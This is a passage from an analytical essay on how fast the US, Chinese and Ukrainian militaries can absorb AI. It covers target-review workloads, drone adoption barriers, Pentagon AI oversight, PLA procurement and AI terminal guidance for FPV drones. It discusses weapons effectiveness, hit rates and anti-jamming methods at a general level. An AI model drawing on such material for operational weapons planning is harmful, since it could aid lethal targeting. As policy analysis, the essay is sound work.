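Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (June 2026). The Pentagon opened a formal investigation but had not released its findings by 26 November, so the public doesn't know whether Maven proposed the school as a target,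 who saw the warnings, or how long anyone spent checking.

The explanations in the press could all be true at once. Software that works from an old record will repeat the record's mistakes, and an officer in a hurry is less likely to catch them. If 100 officers each review targets for 12 hours a day, they have 72 minutes for each target at 1,000 targets a day and about 14 minutes at 5,000. A military that multiplies its targets without adding reviewers therefore has less time to catch mistakes in its records, even if the model makes no errors of its own.

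### The eight barriers

The first limit is technical. Steckler reports that the best object-recognition programs perform about 30% worse on processors small enough for a drone than in the laboratory. The programs are also easy to fool. American marines once got past an AI camera by hiding in cardboard boxes and pretending to be trees. Larger aircraft can carry better computers, so Steckler expects capable uncrewed wingmen for fighter jets well before capable small drones.

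Industry is a barrier because American factories can't yet make cheap drones in large numbers. One manufacturer said that building them in the United States is "literally 100 times more expensive", since the rules restrict Chinese parts in weapons. American labour also costs more. A Ukrainian maker pays its average worker $500 a month, about a tenth of what a comparable American earns. In one quick success, SpektreWorks, a company with perhaps fifteen employees, won a $30 million contract in summer 2025 for a cheap attack drone, the LUCAS, which was flying in combat less than a year later. It is unclear whether such a small firm can make the drone in bulk.

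His example of cultural resistance is the programme his own squadron served in. In Iraq in 2006, an Army task force flew drones alongside Apache attack helicopters. The colonel who commanded the brigade says this raised the mission success rate from 80% to as much as 95%. From 2014 the Army paired Apaches with the Shadow, an ageing surveillance drone, to help helicopter pilots see more, rather than building on the earlier success by asking what drones do better than helicopters. The Shadow took a long time to launch, could not fly in weather that Apaches could handle, and added to the work of busy crews. Some units left theirs behind when they deployed, but the Army kept the pairing until 2025. In 2016 its aviation chief had argued against buying more drones because "you start taking away from manned platforms".

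Bureaucracy hurt the Replicator programme, which the Biden administration launched in 2023 to field thousands of cheap drones within two years. By August 2025 it had delivered only hundreds, most of them Switchblades at about $100,000 each. Replicator had no budget of its own, so it had to buy through the armed services' existing contracts. A committee of the services chose the aircraft, and separate offices managed the Switchblade's aircraft and its munition. The Pentagon has since merged offices of this kind, which may help, but the F-35 fighter has had a single office since 2001 and still ran $250 billion over its expected cost.

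Congress can block a change that a military service wants. For more than a decade the Air Force has tried to retire the Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone, and spend the money on one that copes better with jamming. Congressional committees have repeatedly stopped it because they dislike the replacement plans.

Testing took most of the short life of the Fire Scout, an uncrewed Navy helicopter. The Navy signed the contract in 2012 and the aircraft flew a year later, but it needed six years of development and safety assessment before it could go on operations in 2019. A series of accidents grounded the fleet in 2020, and in 2024 the Navy decided to give it up.

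Integration means fitting a weapon into units used to working in other ways. Replicator sent drones to units that had no doctrine for using them. The Army's new training course on small attack drones lasts three weeks, while Ukrainian soldiers say a pilot needs about three months to become even minimally effective.

The last barrier is human oversight of the use of force. Pilots waited about five minutes for permission to fire in Iraq in the early 2000s and up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s. Using a drone to find a target in seconds helps little if the operator then waits an hour for permission to fire. Pentagon Directive 3000.09, the policy on autonomous weapons, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which leaves commanders considerable discretion.

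### What a total war would change

Steckler thinks a total war with an opponent such as China would lower most of these obstacles but not all of them, despite the common argument that a real war would remove them.

| Barrier | What total war would probably do |
|---|---|
| Technical | More money and talent, though the hardest problems may not yield |
| Cultural | Resistance at the start, then rapid change as the losses mount |
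| Bureaucratic | Much faster decisions; in 1942 the War Production Board began work within weeks of Pearl Harbor |
| Political | Among the first to fall |
| Industrial | Higher output, but no quick source of batteries, rare earths or basic chips outside China |
| Testing | Shorter, and more favourable to cheap, simple systems |
| Integration | Still slow, because doctrine, training and supply all have to change |
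| Oversight | Faster approvals, with people still approving the use of force |

Steckler uses Ukraine's F-16s as evidence of how long integration takes. The United States agreed in May 2023 to send the jets, but the first arrived in August 2024 and took several more months to make much difference, even though Ukraine was fighting for its survival. He concludes that what a military has built and practised before a war will matter far more than what it improvises once the war begins.

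The argument is a reason not to rely on wartime urgency, but it also implies a limit on what a better model could do, because no model can supply a battery factory on the day a war starts.

### Existing jobs and threatened careers

AI tools that help people do their existing jobs spread very fast. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for commercial chatbots, had 80,000 users at its launch in December 2025 and 1.5 million by June (Constantin 2026, *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*). In September, more than two million people used it in a single week (Graham 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). About three million military and civilian staff have access to it (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*).

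About two-thirds of the people with access opened GenAI.mil that week, but far fewer rely on it. Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*, counts about one person in six as a power user. Staff use the platform for work such as drafting reports to Congress, which officials boasted about in Hale (2026), *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*. Drafting reports faster doesn't take a command away from any officer. User counts also don't measure whether the force fights better.

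The X-47B, the carrier drone that Horowitz cites, illustrates how a military may limit a technology that could replace the people in charge. The drone landed itself on a carrier in July 2013, but three years later the Navy replaced its planned uncrewed surveillance and strike aircraft with a tanker, Boeing's MQ-25, which leaves attacks to crewed fighters.

The tanker also met a practical need. Carrier fighters were using many of their flights to refuel one another, and a drone tanker would free them for combat. The X-47B was also a demonstrator, not a finished weapon. The decision fits adoption-capacity theory, but it would have made some sense even if offending pilots had not been a concern.

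Steckler found similar signs in the way the Army treats its specialists. Its drone operators are enlisted soldiers with lower pay and education requirements than the people who fly crewed aircraft. Its new robotics technicians won't serve below the level of a brigade, which has several thousand soldiers, so the small units that would use the drones won't have one. Soldiers in the Army's AI scholar programme have had worse promotion prospects than the Army as a whole, which gives ambitious officers a reason to avoid it.

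On 30 September, Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer to bring together the military's scattered drone efforts. An internal memo of 30 November set 4 December as the date for directing the services on robotics career fields and 1 October 2027 for the command's initial capability (Vincent 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Each service will also set up its own component (Myers and Tucker 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*).

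The plan resembles what worked for naval aviation, where the Bureau of Aeronautics and the rule that aviators command carriers gave young fliers a path to senior rank. Those measures took about two decades to produce the officers who ran the carrier war. Hegseth has given the new command a year, and a full combatant command needs authorization from Congress. If Congress doesn't authorize it, under the memo he can delegate the powers he already has, but a successor could take them back.

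### Money and orders

In April 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress for $1.5 trillion for the next fiscal year, 42% more than this year. The request includes $75 billion for drones and defences against them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). France spent less on its whole military in 2025 than the Pentagon wants for drones and drone defences. Most of this money, $54.6 billion, would go to Replicator's successor, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which would get about 240 times the $225.9 million it had this year. Few organizations could spend such a large increase well. Steckler warns that extra money without other reforms may lead the Pentagon to buy immature technology or fall back on expensive old systems.

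The money isn't certain either. Most of the group's share depends on reconciliation (Breaking Defense, 2026), a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget measures by a simple majority. The Pentagon is counting on it for $350 billion of the whole request (DefenseScoop, 2026).

According to MeriTalk, a separate $58.5 billion would pay for AI and for linking the services' command systems, including $46 billion for a multi-year effort to build a "sovereign AI arsenal". Steckler cites $4.2 billion for "sovereign AI infrastructure", which may be only one part of that effort.

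Trump's orders also favour speed. In *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, he told agencies to make the most advanced frontier models broadly available to national security staff "without delay". He gave them 120 days to update their buying procedures so that staff would have models at least as capable as the public's. The memorandum replaced a Biden-era one, and Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift in priority from cautious governance to rapid adoption.

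Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, reads it nearly the opposite way, as part of a turn toward caution by an administration that had at first left AI companies fairly free. Klare has some grounds, since Trump also required that military AI be reliable and controllable, kept commanders accountable for its use, and asked for standard testing methods within 120 days. He ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. But the planned AI test range depends on money from Congress, and the Pentagon had already cut its main testing office.

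### Whether testing slows adoption or makes it possible

In May 2025 the Pentagon cut that office's staff by nearly 74% and its budget by 80%, Steckler reports. The argument for the cuts is that slow approval leaves soldiers without equipment their enemies already have. Ukraine used to take one to two years to test and approve an uncrewed system and now takes as little as two weeks. One Ukrainian soldier told Steckler that he and his comrades do not worry about failures: "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it."

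People will also avoid equipment they don't trust. In 2024, while the US Navy was fighting the Houthis, a warship's captain put off installing an AI software update because he was unsure about using it in combat. The Pentagon's Responsible AI approach, set out in 2022, was meant to build trust and so speed adoption, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 audit by the Government Accountability Office, which reports to Congress.

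The Pentagon has since neglected oversight of responsible AI use. Officials told GAO that the department had 378 uses of AI as of February, but the office overseeing responsible use had filled only three of its ten authorized posts, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). *Pentagon Responsible AI* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), a blog's summary of GAO's audit, reports that the council coordinating the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and that 29 of the 64 tasks in the 2022 plan were still incomplete in April 2026. It adds that the office is unlikely to fill its vacancies while reorganizing. The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and address the staffing.

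GAO also asked ten parts of the department about one AI use each. Four said that none of the requirements for their system matched the Responsible AI principles, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's output, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). The results from these ten selected cases can't be generalized to all 378. The Pentagon also has trouble identifying its AI specialists. As of September 2025, it had not completed a timeline for defining its AI workforce, which GAO had recommended.

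GenAI.mil gained more than a million users while the oversight office was nearly empty, which counts against the view that adoption depends on trust built by testing. But someone who drafts a report with a chatbot can read it before sending it, and a drone team can replace a bad $500 drone. The captain of a warship under missile attack has no second chance, so he was right to want evidence. For systems whose failures can't be undone, cutting the testers will probably slow adoption or put equipment in soldiers' hands that fails when they need it. The United States rushed the B-29 bomber into production before it had finished testing it, and lost more of the aircraft to engine trouble than to enemy fire.

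The captain's decision is a single anecdote, and he seems to have been as troubled by the lack of doctrine and training as by any lack of tests. But it suggests that a military can save months by approving a system faster, then lose that time when commanders decline to turn it on.

### What restraint would give up

Graham reported that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, answered the September calls for a slowdown by saying that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach". But a pause in training new models would not disarm anyone, because the military would keep Maven, GenAI.mil and every model it already has. In most of its work, it is far from using those fully. Cyber operations are the exception, since a stronger model is useful there almost at once.

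A ban on frontier models inside the armed forces would take away more capability. Two million people would lose a tool they use, and by the figures in Steckler's study, Maven's capacity would fall from 5,000 targets a day to 1,000. That would still have been enough for an average day over Iran, but it might not be enough against China, which has far more targets. A milder rule, setting a minimum time for a person to check each target, would reduce speed that the air campaign over Iran mostly did not need.

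The United States has yet to field large numbers of weapons that choose their own targets, and Steckler finds that human pilots still outperform them. Forgoing them for a few years would mainly mean giving up a possible future capability. The effect of the rule depends largely on whether it also covers software that steers a drone to a target its pilot has already selected, which is cheap and works now. A study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, which Steckler cites, found that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones that reach their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. At the middle of each range, an army that wants 100 drones to arrive must launch about 670 without the software and about 130 with it. The extra losses would be especially expensive for the United States, which pays many times more for each drone than its rivals do.

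Restraint would do the most lasting damage if it spread from AI models to the slow work around them, such as training drone pilots, creating careers for them, building battery plants and testing equipment against jamming. An AI laboratory that has kept its staff and chips can resume training models soon after a pause ends. The Army cannot make up several missed years of training pilots and building factories as quickly, and Steckler doubts it would have time to do so during a war.

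These estimates apply only while the military absorbs AI slowly. If the new command gets its funding and officers, and units learn to use a better model within weeks of receiving it, each month of delay at the frontier will hurt the United States more than it does today.

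## How much AI the Chinese military can absorb

The United States could hold back for some time without being overtaken if China, its main rival, were even slower to put AI to use. China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), want military AI and can buy or copy most of what they want, so they meet the first two conditions for overtaking a state that holds back. It is much less certain that they can reorganize to use it, and their ability to do so differs between a drone factory, a hacking unit and a joint headquarters.

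### What the PLA wants AI for

Chinese planners describe military modernization as three overlapping processes. Mechanization supplies modern vehicles, ships and aircraft, informatization connects them in networks, and intelligentization adds AI. The official goal for 2027 is to speed up all three together. Chinese strategists expect the next revolution in warfare, which they call "intelligentized" warfare, to come once armed forces have built AI and big data into everything they do.

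*Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025*, the U.S. Department of Defense's latest annual report to Congress, describes Multi-Domain Precision Warfare as the PLA's central idea for a war with the United States. The PLA would gather data from satellites, aircraft, ships and ground sensors in one network under a central command, use AI to find weak points in the way American forces operate, and strike them. In testimony to the commission that advises Congress on China, Stokes (2024) gave satellite links and supply systems as examples of such weak points and argued that only computers could find and target them fast enough in a real war.

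The Central Military Commission, the body through which Xi Jinping runs the PLA, set the 2027 goal in 2019, when language models had hardly any military use. China would therefore probably still want military AI if the United States paused.

In a chapter of Frohman and Rausch's *The PLA's Long March toward a World-Class Military* (2025), Meia Nouwens reviewed articles by PLA officers and researchers. Several of these writers imagine a "command brain" that divides decisions between people and machines. Machines would take over most tactical decisions, such as air defence, because people react too slowly. They would also take over part of the command of campaigns, including deciding when to start and end them, choosing targets, and appointing or removing campaign commanders. People would keep the decisions to go to war and to use nuclear weapons.

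Nouwens points out that these authors don't seem to have considered that tactical decisions can have strategic effects. Software that destroyed the wrong radar could escalate a war even if the decision to escalate was reserved for people. She also warns that the articles reflect their authors' personal views and may not match what the PLA is building. Chinese academics themselves consider the technology to be at an early stage.

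### What it has bought

The best public evidence on the PLA's AI purchases comes from *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It covers 2,857 AI-related contract awards that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024, including anything that helps to develop or deploy AI or autonomous systems, from language models to warehouse robots. The PLA published 1,249 such awards between May and December 2024, a fifth more than in the same months of 2023.

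The 2,090 notices that gave a price total $535.5 million, less than 0.1% of Chinese military spending over the two years, and average about $256,000 each. By comparison, the Pentagon's awards to four AI companies have a combined ceiling of $800 million. The true Chinese total is almost certainly higher, because the data exclude classified contracts.

Some of the purchases are fairly ordinary, such as a speech translation system from iFlytek Digital. Others are closer to combat. Harbin Engineering University won a contract for software that lets a swarm of underwater drones keep formation and replan its mission, and an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences won one for AI that detects magnetic anomalies, which can reveal a submarine.

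The PLA's requests for proposals show what it wants before it awards any contracts. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* found requests for tools to detect American ships on and under the sea, counter American satellites, and make and detect deepfakes. Most requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests that the PLA is experimenting and building prototypes. Turning a six-month prototype into a tool that a brigade has trained with would take much more work.

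The PLA also uses widely available open-weight models. ChinaTechNews' *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026) describes a report by two committees of the US House of Representatives, which cites a PLA procurement request for servers able to run DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen for a command system. The PLA has used AI models in cyber exercises for "intelligent attack" and has explored running Kimi and MiniMax models on isolated networks to write software. People linked to a military cyber-intelligence unit visited the headquarters of Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, several times, most recently in August, but the committees don't know what they discussed. The Republican chairmen of both committees want to restrict Chinese models in the United States, so they had a reason to stress the military links, though the procurement records come from the PLA itself.

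American models may also be helping the Chinese military absorb AI. Chinese military researchers have reportedly used models from OpenAI and Anthropic to train defence systems (Baptista 2026, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*). An American pause would deny these researchers better models to learn from, but they would keep any open models they had already downloaded.

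### How well military-civil fusion works

Military-civil fusion is the Chinese policy of drawing on commercial firms and universities to strengthen the armed forces. Deng Xiaoping began with nearly the opposite policy in 1978, encouraging arms makers to produce civilian goods. Hu Jintao introduced fusion in 2007, and Xi made it a national strategy in 2015. Conferences, research grants, industry associations, state laboratories and industrial parks give the PLA a chance to build new commercial AI work into military systems.

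McFaul and colleagues examined the 338 suppliers that had won at least two contracts. Of these, 243 declared no state ownership, and two-thirds of those had been founded after 2010. The 243 firms won 764 contracts, more than either the state-owned companies or the research institutions. But the state-owned companies won more money, $242.9 million compared with $100.8 million for the 243 firms, and their average contract was more than four times as large.

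New firms won 61% of the time when they were among the listed bidders, almost the same rate as the state-owned companies' 63%. That looks like real competition in an industry where outsiders used to have little chance. But the notices name only the three strongest bidders, so these rates leave out weaker bids. McFaul and colleagues also can't tell whether fusion brought the new firms in or whether they came because military work can be more profitable than selling to civilians.

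Other American assessments are more skeptical. Stokes calls the scope of fusion ambiguous in practice, and the U.S. Department of Defense thinks the state-owned arms companies have little reason to cut costs because they face little competition. Segal thinks China has a different advantage, because the Communist Party is clearly in charge and so has a more stable relationship with Chinese technology firms than Washington has with American ones.

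Military-civil fusion helps the PLA get technology, but a company that supplies an excellent algorithm can't make the air force share its radar data with the navy.

### Officers, data and doctrine

Senior Chinese leaders complain of "peace disease", their name for the lack of recent combat experience. China last fought a major war in 1979, against Vietnam. The leaders also complain of the "five incapables", which according to Frohman and Rausch means that too many officers can't judge a military situation, understand their orders, make operational decisions, direct troops in combat or deal with surprises.

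CSET found that the PLA wants AI decision aids partly to make up for officers who can't judge a situation. But those officers are also badly placed to notice when the software misjudges one.

The long peace also leaves the PLA short of battle data, so its writers want to recreate old battles and run large numbers of simulated campaigns. The PLA also trains "blue forces" that imitate the equipment and tactics of American units. These methods are useful, but a simulated enemy does only what its designers thought of. Some authors in Nouwens's review insist that the PLA needs a way to evaluate command software before building it, involving experts in both tactics and computing. Nouwens notes that nobody has settled who would be responsible for the evaluations.

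Dishonest records could make this worse. *Peace Disease* (Jones, Heginbotham and Byman, 2026), written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), lists falsified training certificates, fabricated maintenance books and false proficiency reports among the ways corruption might weaken the PLA in a war. A planning program that relied on those maintenance books would assign broken aircraft to missions. The paper draws partly on interviews with sailors, pilots and soldiers from six countries or territories who have dealt with the PLA directly. They can judge how a Chinese pilot flies, but they see much less of the software in a Chinese headquarters.

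The PLA's doctrine also changes slowly. It issued the previous generation in 1999 and began the current one 21 years later, in November 2020, with a trial outline for joint operations. It is still writing dozens of texts to go under that outline, and its leaders complain that they can't make rolling updates as they learn. A force that updates its doctrine this slowly will struggle to keep up with AI models that change every few months.

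### Central command and the purges

Every PLA unit has a political commissar alongside its commander. In a 2025 paper for the research institute RAND, Timothy Heath argues that leaders who fear coups promote officers for loyalty, split command and centralize control, each of which makes an army worse at fighting. He told reporters that a US–China war was a "remote possibility". Other experts quoted by Egypt Independent rejected his conclusions because Xi has made control of Taiwan, by force if necessary, his main military goal. Both views could be right, since a government can prepare seriously for war while structuring its army to protect itself from its own generals.

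Central control affects which kind of AI the PLA can absorb. Some PLA writers want to flatten the command system so that units at the edge of the battlefield can act on their own data. That would require the Party to trust junior officers, which it has been reluctant to do. A central "brain" that sends orders to every unit would suit the Party much better, and the PLA might adopt it faster than adoption-capacity theory suggests because senior leaders would keep control. But it would be fragile. Jones and colleagues recommend that the United States attack PLA networks early in a war, and units used to waiting for orders would then have to improvise.

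They also doubt that the PLA would be good at dynamic targeting, which means finding and hitting unplanned targets, such as a missile launcher that has just moved. Maven helps American forces do this. China could probably get the software, but using it requires military services that share data quickly and officers who act without asking permission.

The purges have made reform harder to organize. In January 2026 the government announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, then the PLA's top general, and Liu Zhenli, another member of the Central Military Commission (CNA, *China removes ex-top general Zhang from Central Military Commission*, 2026). By late September the Politburo had expelled both from the Party and the armed forces, and important posts were vacant (The Straits Times, *China's purges of top military commanders spur questions about war-waging ability*, 2026). The commission had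 shrunk from six members under Xi to one, according to Li's *China Ousts 4 More Senior Military Commanders In Widening Purges* (2026) in the Epoch Times, a newspaper hostile to the Party. Li adds that Zhang and Liu were among the few serving generals with combat experience, which both gained fighting Vietnam, and cites a CSIS estimate that Xi has probably purged more than 100 senior commanders since 2022.

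New generals have taken over some of the main commands, but acting or unconfirmed officers appear to hold many other senior posts, according to CNA's *What China's new PLA leaders reveal about Xi's unfinished military rebuild* (2026). An acting commander has little reason to risk his career on an untested AI system.

The purges could also help the PLA absorb AI. Officials have justified them partly by saying that the officers damaged the PLA's ability to fight (Tirk 2026). Horowitz's theory holds that old organizations are rigid because so many people in them can block a change, and removing a hundred senior officers leaves fewer people who can. But this helps only if their replacements want reform and dare to attempt it, and Jones and colleagues think Xi may be choosing loyalty over skill.

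### The case that China absorbs better than this

Branko Ruzic, a defence analyst, thinks American planners should worry much more. In *Constraint Breeds Lethality* (2026), published by the US Army War College, he argues that the West has good technology but takes five to ten years to field it, while Russia has poorer technology but adapts it within weeks. China, in his view, combines Western technology with Russian speed. He attributes this to military-civil fusion, a state that can set technical standards for both soldiers and companies, and an industrial policy that doesn't wait for a war.

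Ruzic acknowledges that he inferred this from outside indicators, because outsiders can't see how Chinese institutions work. The indicators are fairly thin. He cites a March 2026 exercise off Zhuhai, in which swarms of uncrewed boats patrolled and intercepted other vessels, and a 2024 exercise that rehearsed a blockade of Taiwan. The Zhuhai exercise suggests that the boats work in conditions the PLA chose, and the blockade exercise had little to do with AI. The PLA also hasn't had the chance to adapt in combat, as the Russians did in Ukraine, although the U.S. Department of Defense reports that lessons from that war increasingly appear in PLA exercises.

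Ruzic also cites Wang Ronghui's articles in PLA Daily on "dissipative warfare", which means throwing an enemy's military, political and economic systems into disorder faster than the enemy can restore order. Ruzic thinks the idea targets the delays that human review and certification cause in Western forces. If so, Chinese planners could exploit a rule that people must check every target. But a Chinese commander who has to consult a commissar and a distant headquarters also loses time.

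China's factories are stronger evidence that its military can absorb AI than its exercises are. China now spends more each year on military equipment than the United States does, according to a Washington consultancy's study described in CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says* (2026). It is also the world's largest commercial shipbuilder, and its firms dominate the market for small drone parts. China hardly faces the industrial barrier that Steckler found in the United States.

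Cyber operations are another strength. In 2024 Chinese hackers were using AI to study networks and write deceptive messages. By then China had gained hidden access to American infrastructure in the campaign known as Volt Typhoon. A hacking unit can use a better model almost at once, and the "five incapables" matter little to it.

Xi can also reorganize the military by decree. The PLA created the Strategic Support Force in 2016 to handle space, cyber and information warfare, then abolished it in April 2024 and divided its work among three new forces that report directly to the Central Military Commission. Few armed forces would create and scrap a branch in eight years. But getting people to work differently is harder than changing the structure they work in.

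### Copying a drone and using it

Chinese copies have misled American observers before. In 2018 China showed a mock-up of a stealth drone, the CH-7, that looked like the American X-47B. One commentator wrote of the United States, "We were a leader and now we are a laggard." In *Is China Ahead of America in Next-Generation Unmanned Aircraft?*, Gilli and Gilli (2018) replied that a photograph of an aircraft shows almost nothing about its sensors and software. Even at the relatively small rate of 5.9 defects per thousand lines of code, a million lines would contain 5,900 defects that someone has to find.

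They added that even a finished drone would have helped China little, because a network performs only as well as its weakest part. Suppose a Chinese satellite with AI spots an American ship 90% of the time, headquarters passes on the report in time 30% of the time, and the missile then hits 80% of the time. The chain works about 22% of the time (0.9 × 0.3 × 0.8). A model that spots 99% of ships would raise this only to 24%, while a headquarters that passes on 60% of reports in time would raise it to 43%.

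The table applies this distinction to the main uses of AI. The last column is a rough judgement from the evidence above.

| Use | What China can copy or buy | What its forces must change | When it could matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work and coding | Open-weight models on its own servers | Very little | Now |
| Cyber operations | The same models | Little, since specialists already do this work | Now |
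| Cheap drones | Parts and guidance software from its own firms | Training and supply in small units | Within a few years |
| Finding submarines | Algorithms, but not sound recordings of American boats | Anti-submarine crews and sensors, a long-standing weakness | Several years |
| Joint targeting | Models and data software | Data sharing between services, and officers who act on their own | Perhaps a decade |

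Only the first two uses depend much on having the newest general model, and the PLA can already run open models. A six-month American pause would make little difference to joint targeting, the use PLA writers care about most, because the PLA would probably need years to connect any model to its forces.

### What happens if Washington misjudges the PLA

Overestimating the PLA makes restraint look more dangerous than it is. The U.S. Department of Defense found that the AI features advertised at China's 2024 air show were either aspirational or limited to narrow tasks, and that the drones on display generally still needed people to steer them or set their targets in advance. An American official who took the advertisements at face value, or mistook essays in PLA Daily for actual programmes, might cut testing or human checks to keep up with a capability that doesn't exist. That rush could also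 persuade Chinese planners, who measure themselves against the United States, to spend more.

The purges do little to slow a drone factory or a hacking unit, so they are not a reason to dismiss the whole PLA. A government that accepted a ban on self-steering drones because Chinese generals were in disarray would be limiting its own weapons in the area where China is strongest. A government that underestimated the PLA might also sell China more advanced chips, and CSET warns that looser export controls would help the PLA develop and use AI.

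Chinese weaknesses may not last, either. An American government that relied on them would need to watch for unscripted exercises in which the services pass targets to one another, doctrine that changes between generations, and confirmed commanders in the vacant posts. If it waited until China used a working joint targeting system in a war, it would be too late to make up for years of restraint.

Beijing could also misjudge its own forces. Frohman and Rausch conclude that Chinese leaders now seem to doubt that the PLA is ready to fight the United States. If planning software built on false readiness reports convinced those leaders that it was ready, they might start a war that the PLA could not win, and they might see American restraint as another reason to do so.

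## Russia, Ukraine, Iran, Israel and the middle powers

Russia and Ukraine can't afford to train frontier models, but they have the most experience of fighting with AI-guided drones. Their war is the best evidence on whether a poorer state can overtake a richer one that holds back, and in which weapons.

### What guidance software does for a drone

The most common weapon of the war is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small aircraft carrying explosives, which a pilot steers while watching its camera feed through goggles. Kateryna Bondar interviewed dozens of Ukrainian officers and Ukrainian and American manufacturers for CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. Front-line operators told her that most missions with cheap FPV drones succeed only 10–15% of the time. The drones are hard to fly, and the signal can lag by two or three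 seconds, too long to hit a moving truck. Hills and buildings block the radio link, and Russian jammers cut it within 200–300 metres of valuable equipment.

A drone's guidance module is a camera and a small computer that take over from the pilot for the last part of the flight. The pilot finds a truck on the screen and flips a switch. One algorithm then follows the truck from frame to frame while another flies the drone, and a neural network keeps correcting the truck's outline. The pilot can lock on from outside the jammer's range, so the drone can continue the attack after losing its radio link.

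Estimates of how much this helps come from people who fly or sell the drones. Interviewees from several Ukrainian units and companies agreed on the rise from 10–20% to 70–80% that CSIS reports, and drone operators Shashank Joshi quoted on ChinaTalk gave similar numbers. Kirichenko (2025) gives a smaller improvement, from 30–50% to around 80%. His starting figure matches the one Bondar's interviewees gave for highly skilled pilots, so the two estimates may describe different pilots. The Fourth Law, a leading Ukrainian maker of the modules, says they make missions two to four times as successful, according to the newsletter Ukraine's Arms Monitor.

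The nearest thing to a trial is a small test reported by Le Monde. According to RBC-Ukraine, the first ten launches with The Fourth Law's module all hit their targets. A module with a 50% hit rate would hit ten in a row only about once in a thousand tries, so the true rate in the test was almost certainly higher. But a module with a 74% hit rate would do so about once in twenty tries, so the test can't distinguish a good module from a nearly perfect one. The test also provides little evidence of how the module performs against an enemy who has had a year to study it.

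Steckler puts the price of The Fourth Law's module at $300 per drone, but the article he cites, in Ukraine's Arms Monitor, gives that price for another of the company's products, which helps pilots of interceptor drones spot incoming Shaheds. The Fourth Law told Bondar that its module for FPV drones cost $50–100, and DroneXL (2026), a trade publication, puts it at around $70.

The module's price matters less than the hit rate without it. One FPV drone with the module built in sells for $480, and the company says the module adds 10–20% to a drone's cost, so the same drone without it would cost about $420. At a 15% hit rate, the plain drone costs $2,800 per hit. At 75%, the guided one costs $640 per hit, or $960 if the module cost $300. But if ordinary pilots hit 40% of the time, as Kirichenko's range suggests, the plain drone costs only $1,050 per hit, and the $480 guided drone cuts the cost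 per hit by less than half instead of about three-quarters.

Soldiers learn to use the guidance in 30 minutes to a day, according to CSIS, which relied partly on a Ukrainian pilot instructor. Pilots normally need three months to become even minimally effective, so the guidance could save a lot of training time, but only for the final approach. Somebody still has to fly the drone to the right area and find a target.

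Hit rates can also overstate the software's effect, because a "hit" often means that the drone lands within a reasonable distance of a tank, which may disable the tank without destroying it. Drones can also resist jamming without AI. Steckler reports that a growing number trail a fibre-optic cable back to the pilot, carrying a signal that jammers cannot block. A state that gave up self-steering weapons could use these drones instead, though the cable limits their range.

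### From workshop to front line in Ukraine

In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about half a percent of the nearly two million drones it built that year. By October 2025 guidance for the final approach was standard across its FPV fleet, according to DroneXL. Longer-range fixed-wing drones followed in 2026, according to the newsletter Trench Art. The Hornet, made by Eric Schmidt's company, flies more than 200 kilometres and tracks its target with AI. A defence source told Janes that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months (Rozouvan, 2026, *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*).

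Ruzic explains that new equipment reaches Ukrainian soldiers quickly because the fundraising platform United24 and the charity Come Back Alive can pay for what a unit needs within days, while Brave1, a government programme for defence technology, moves civilian inventions into combat within weeks. Developers also work close to the units and update software during the fighting. One Brave1 company went from a prototype to shooting down a Shahed in less than a year, using an interceptor that automated 95% of the engagement, according to Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator* (2026).

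Ukraine also lets units influence what it buys. A unit earns points for each confirmed strike and spends them in Brave1's online marketplace, where one point is worth about $242 of equipment, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Two Ukrainian companies launch mass production of autonomous drones* (2025). Strikes with The Fourth Law's module earn extra points. A company whose drones keep missing should therefore lose customers quickly, without a committee having to cancel a programme. Ukraine had seven drone companies in 2022 and has around 500 now, according to UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian government outlet.

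The analyst Olena Kryzhanivska told Steckler that senior Ukrainian commanders resisted the first FPV drones, and later the fibre-optic ones, because they seemed too low-tech, and gave way only when the alternative was losing more ground. Ukraine also created a separate branch, the Unmanned Systems Forces, giving drone officers their own command. This fits adoption-capacity theory, because even an army fighting for its country's survival had to change its habits and structure.

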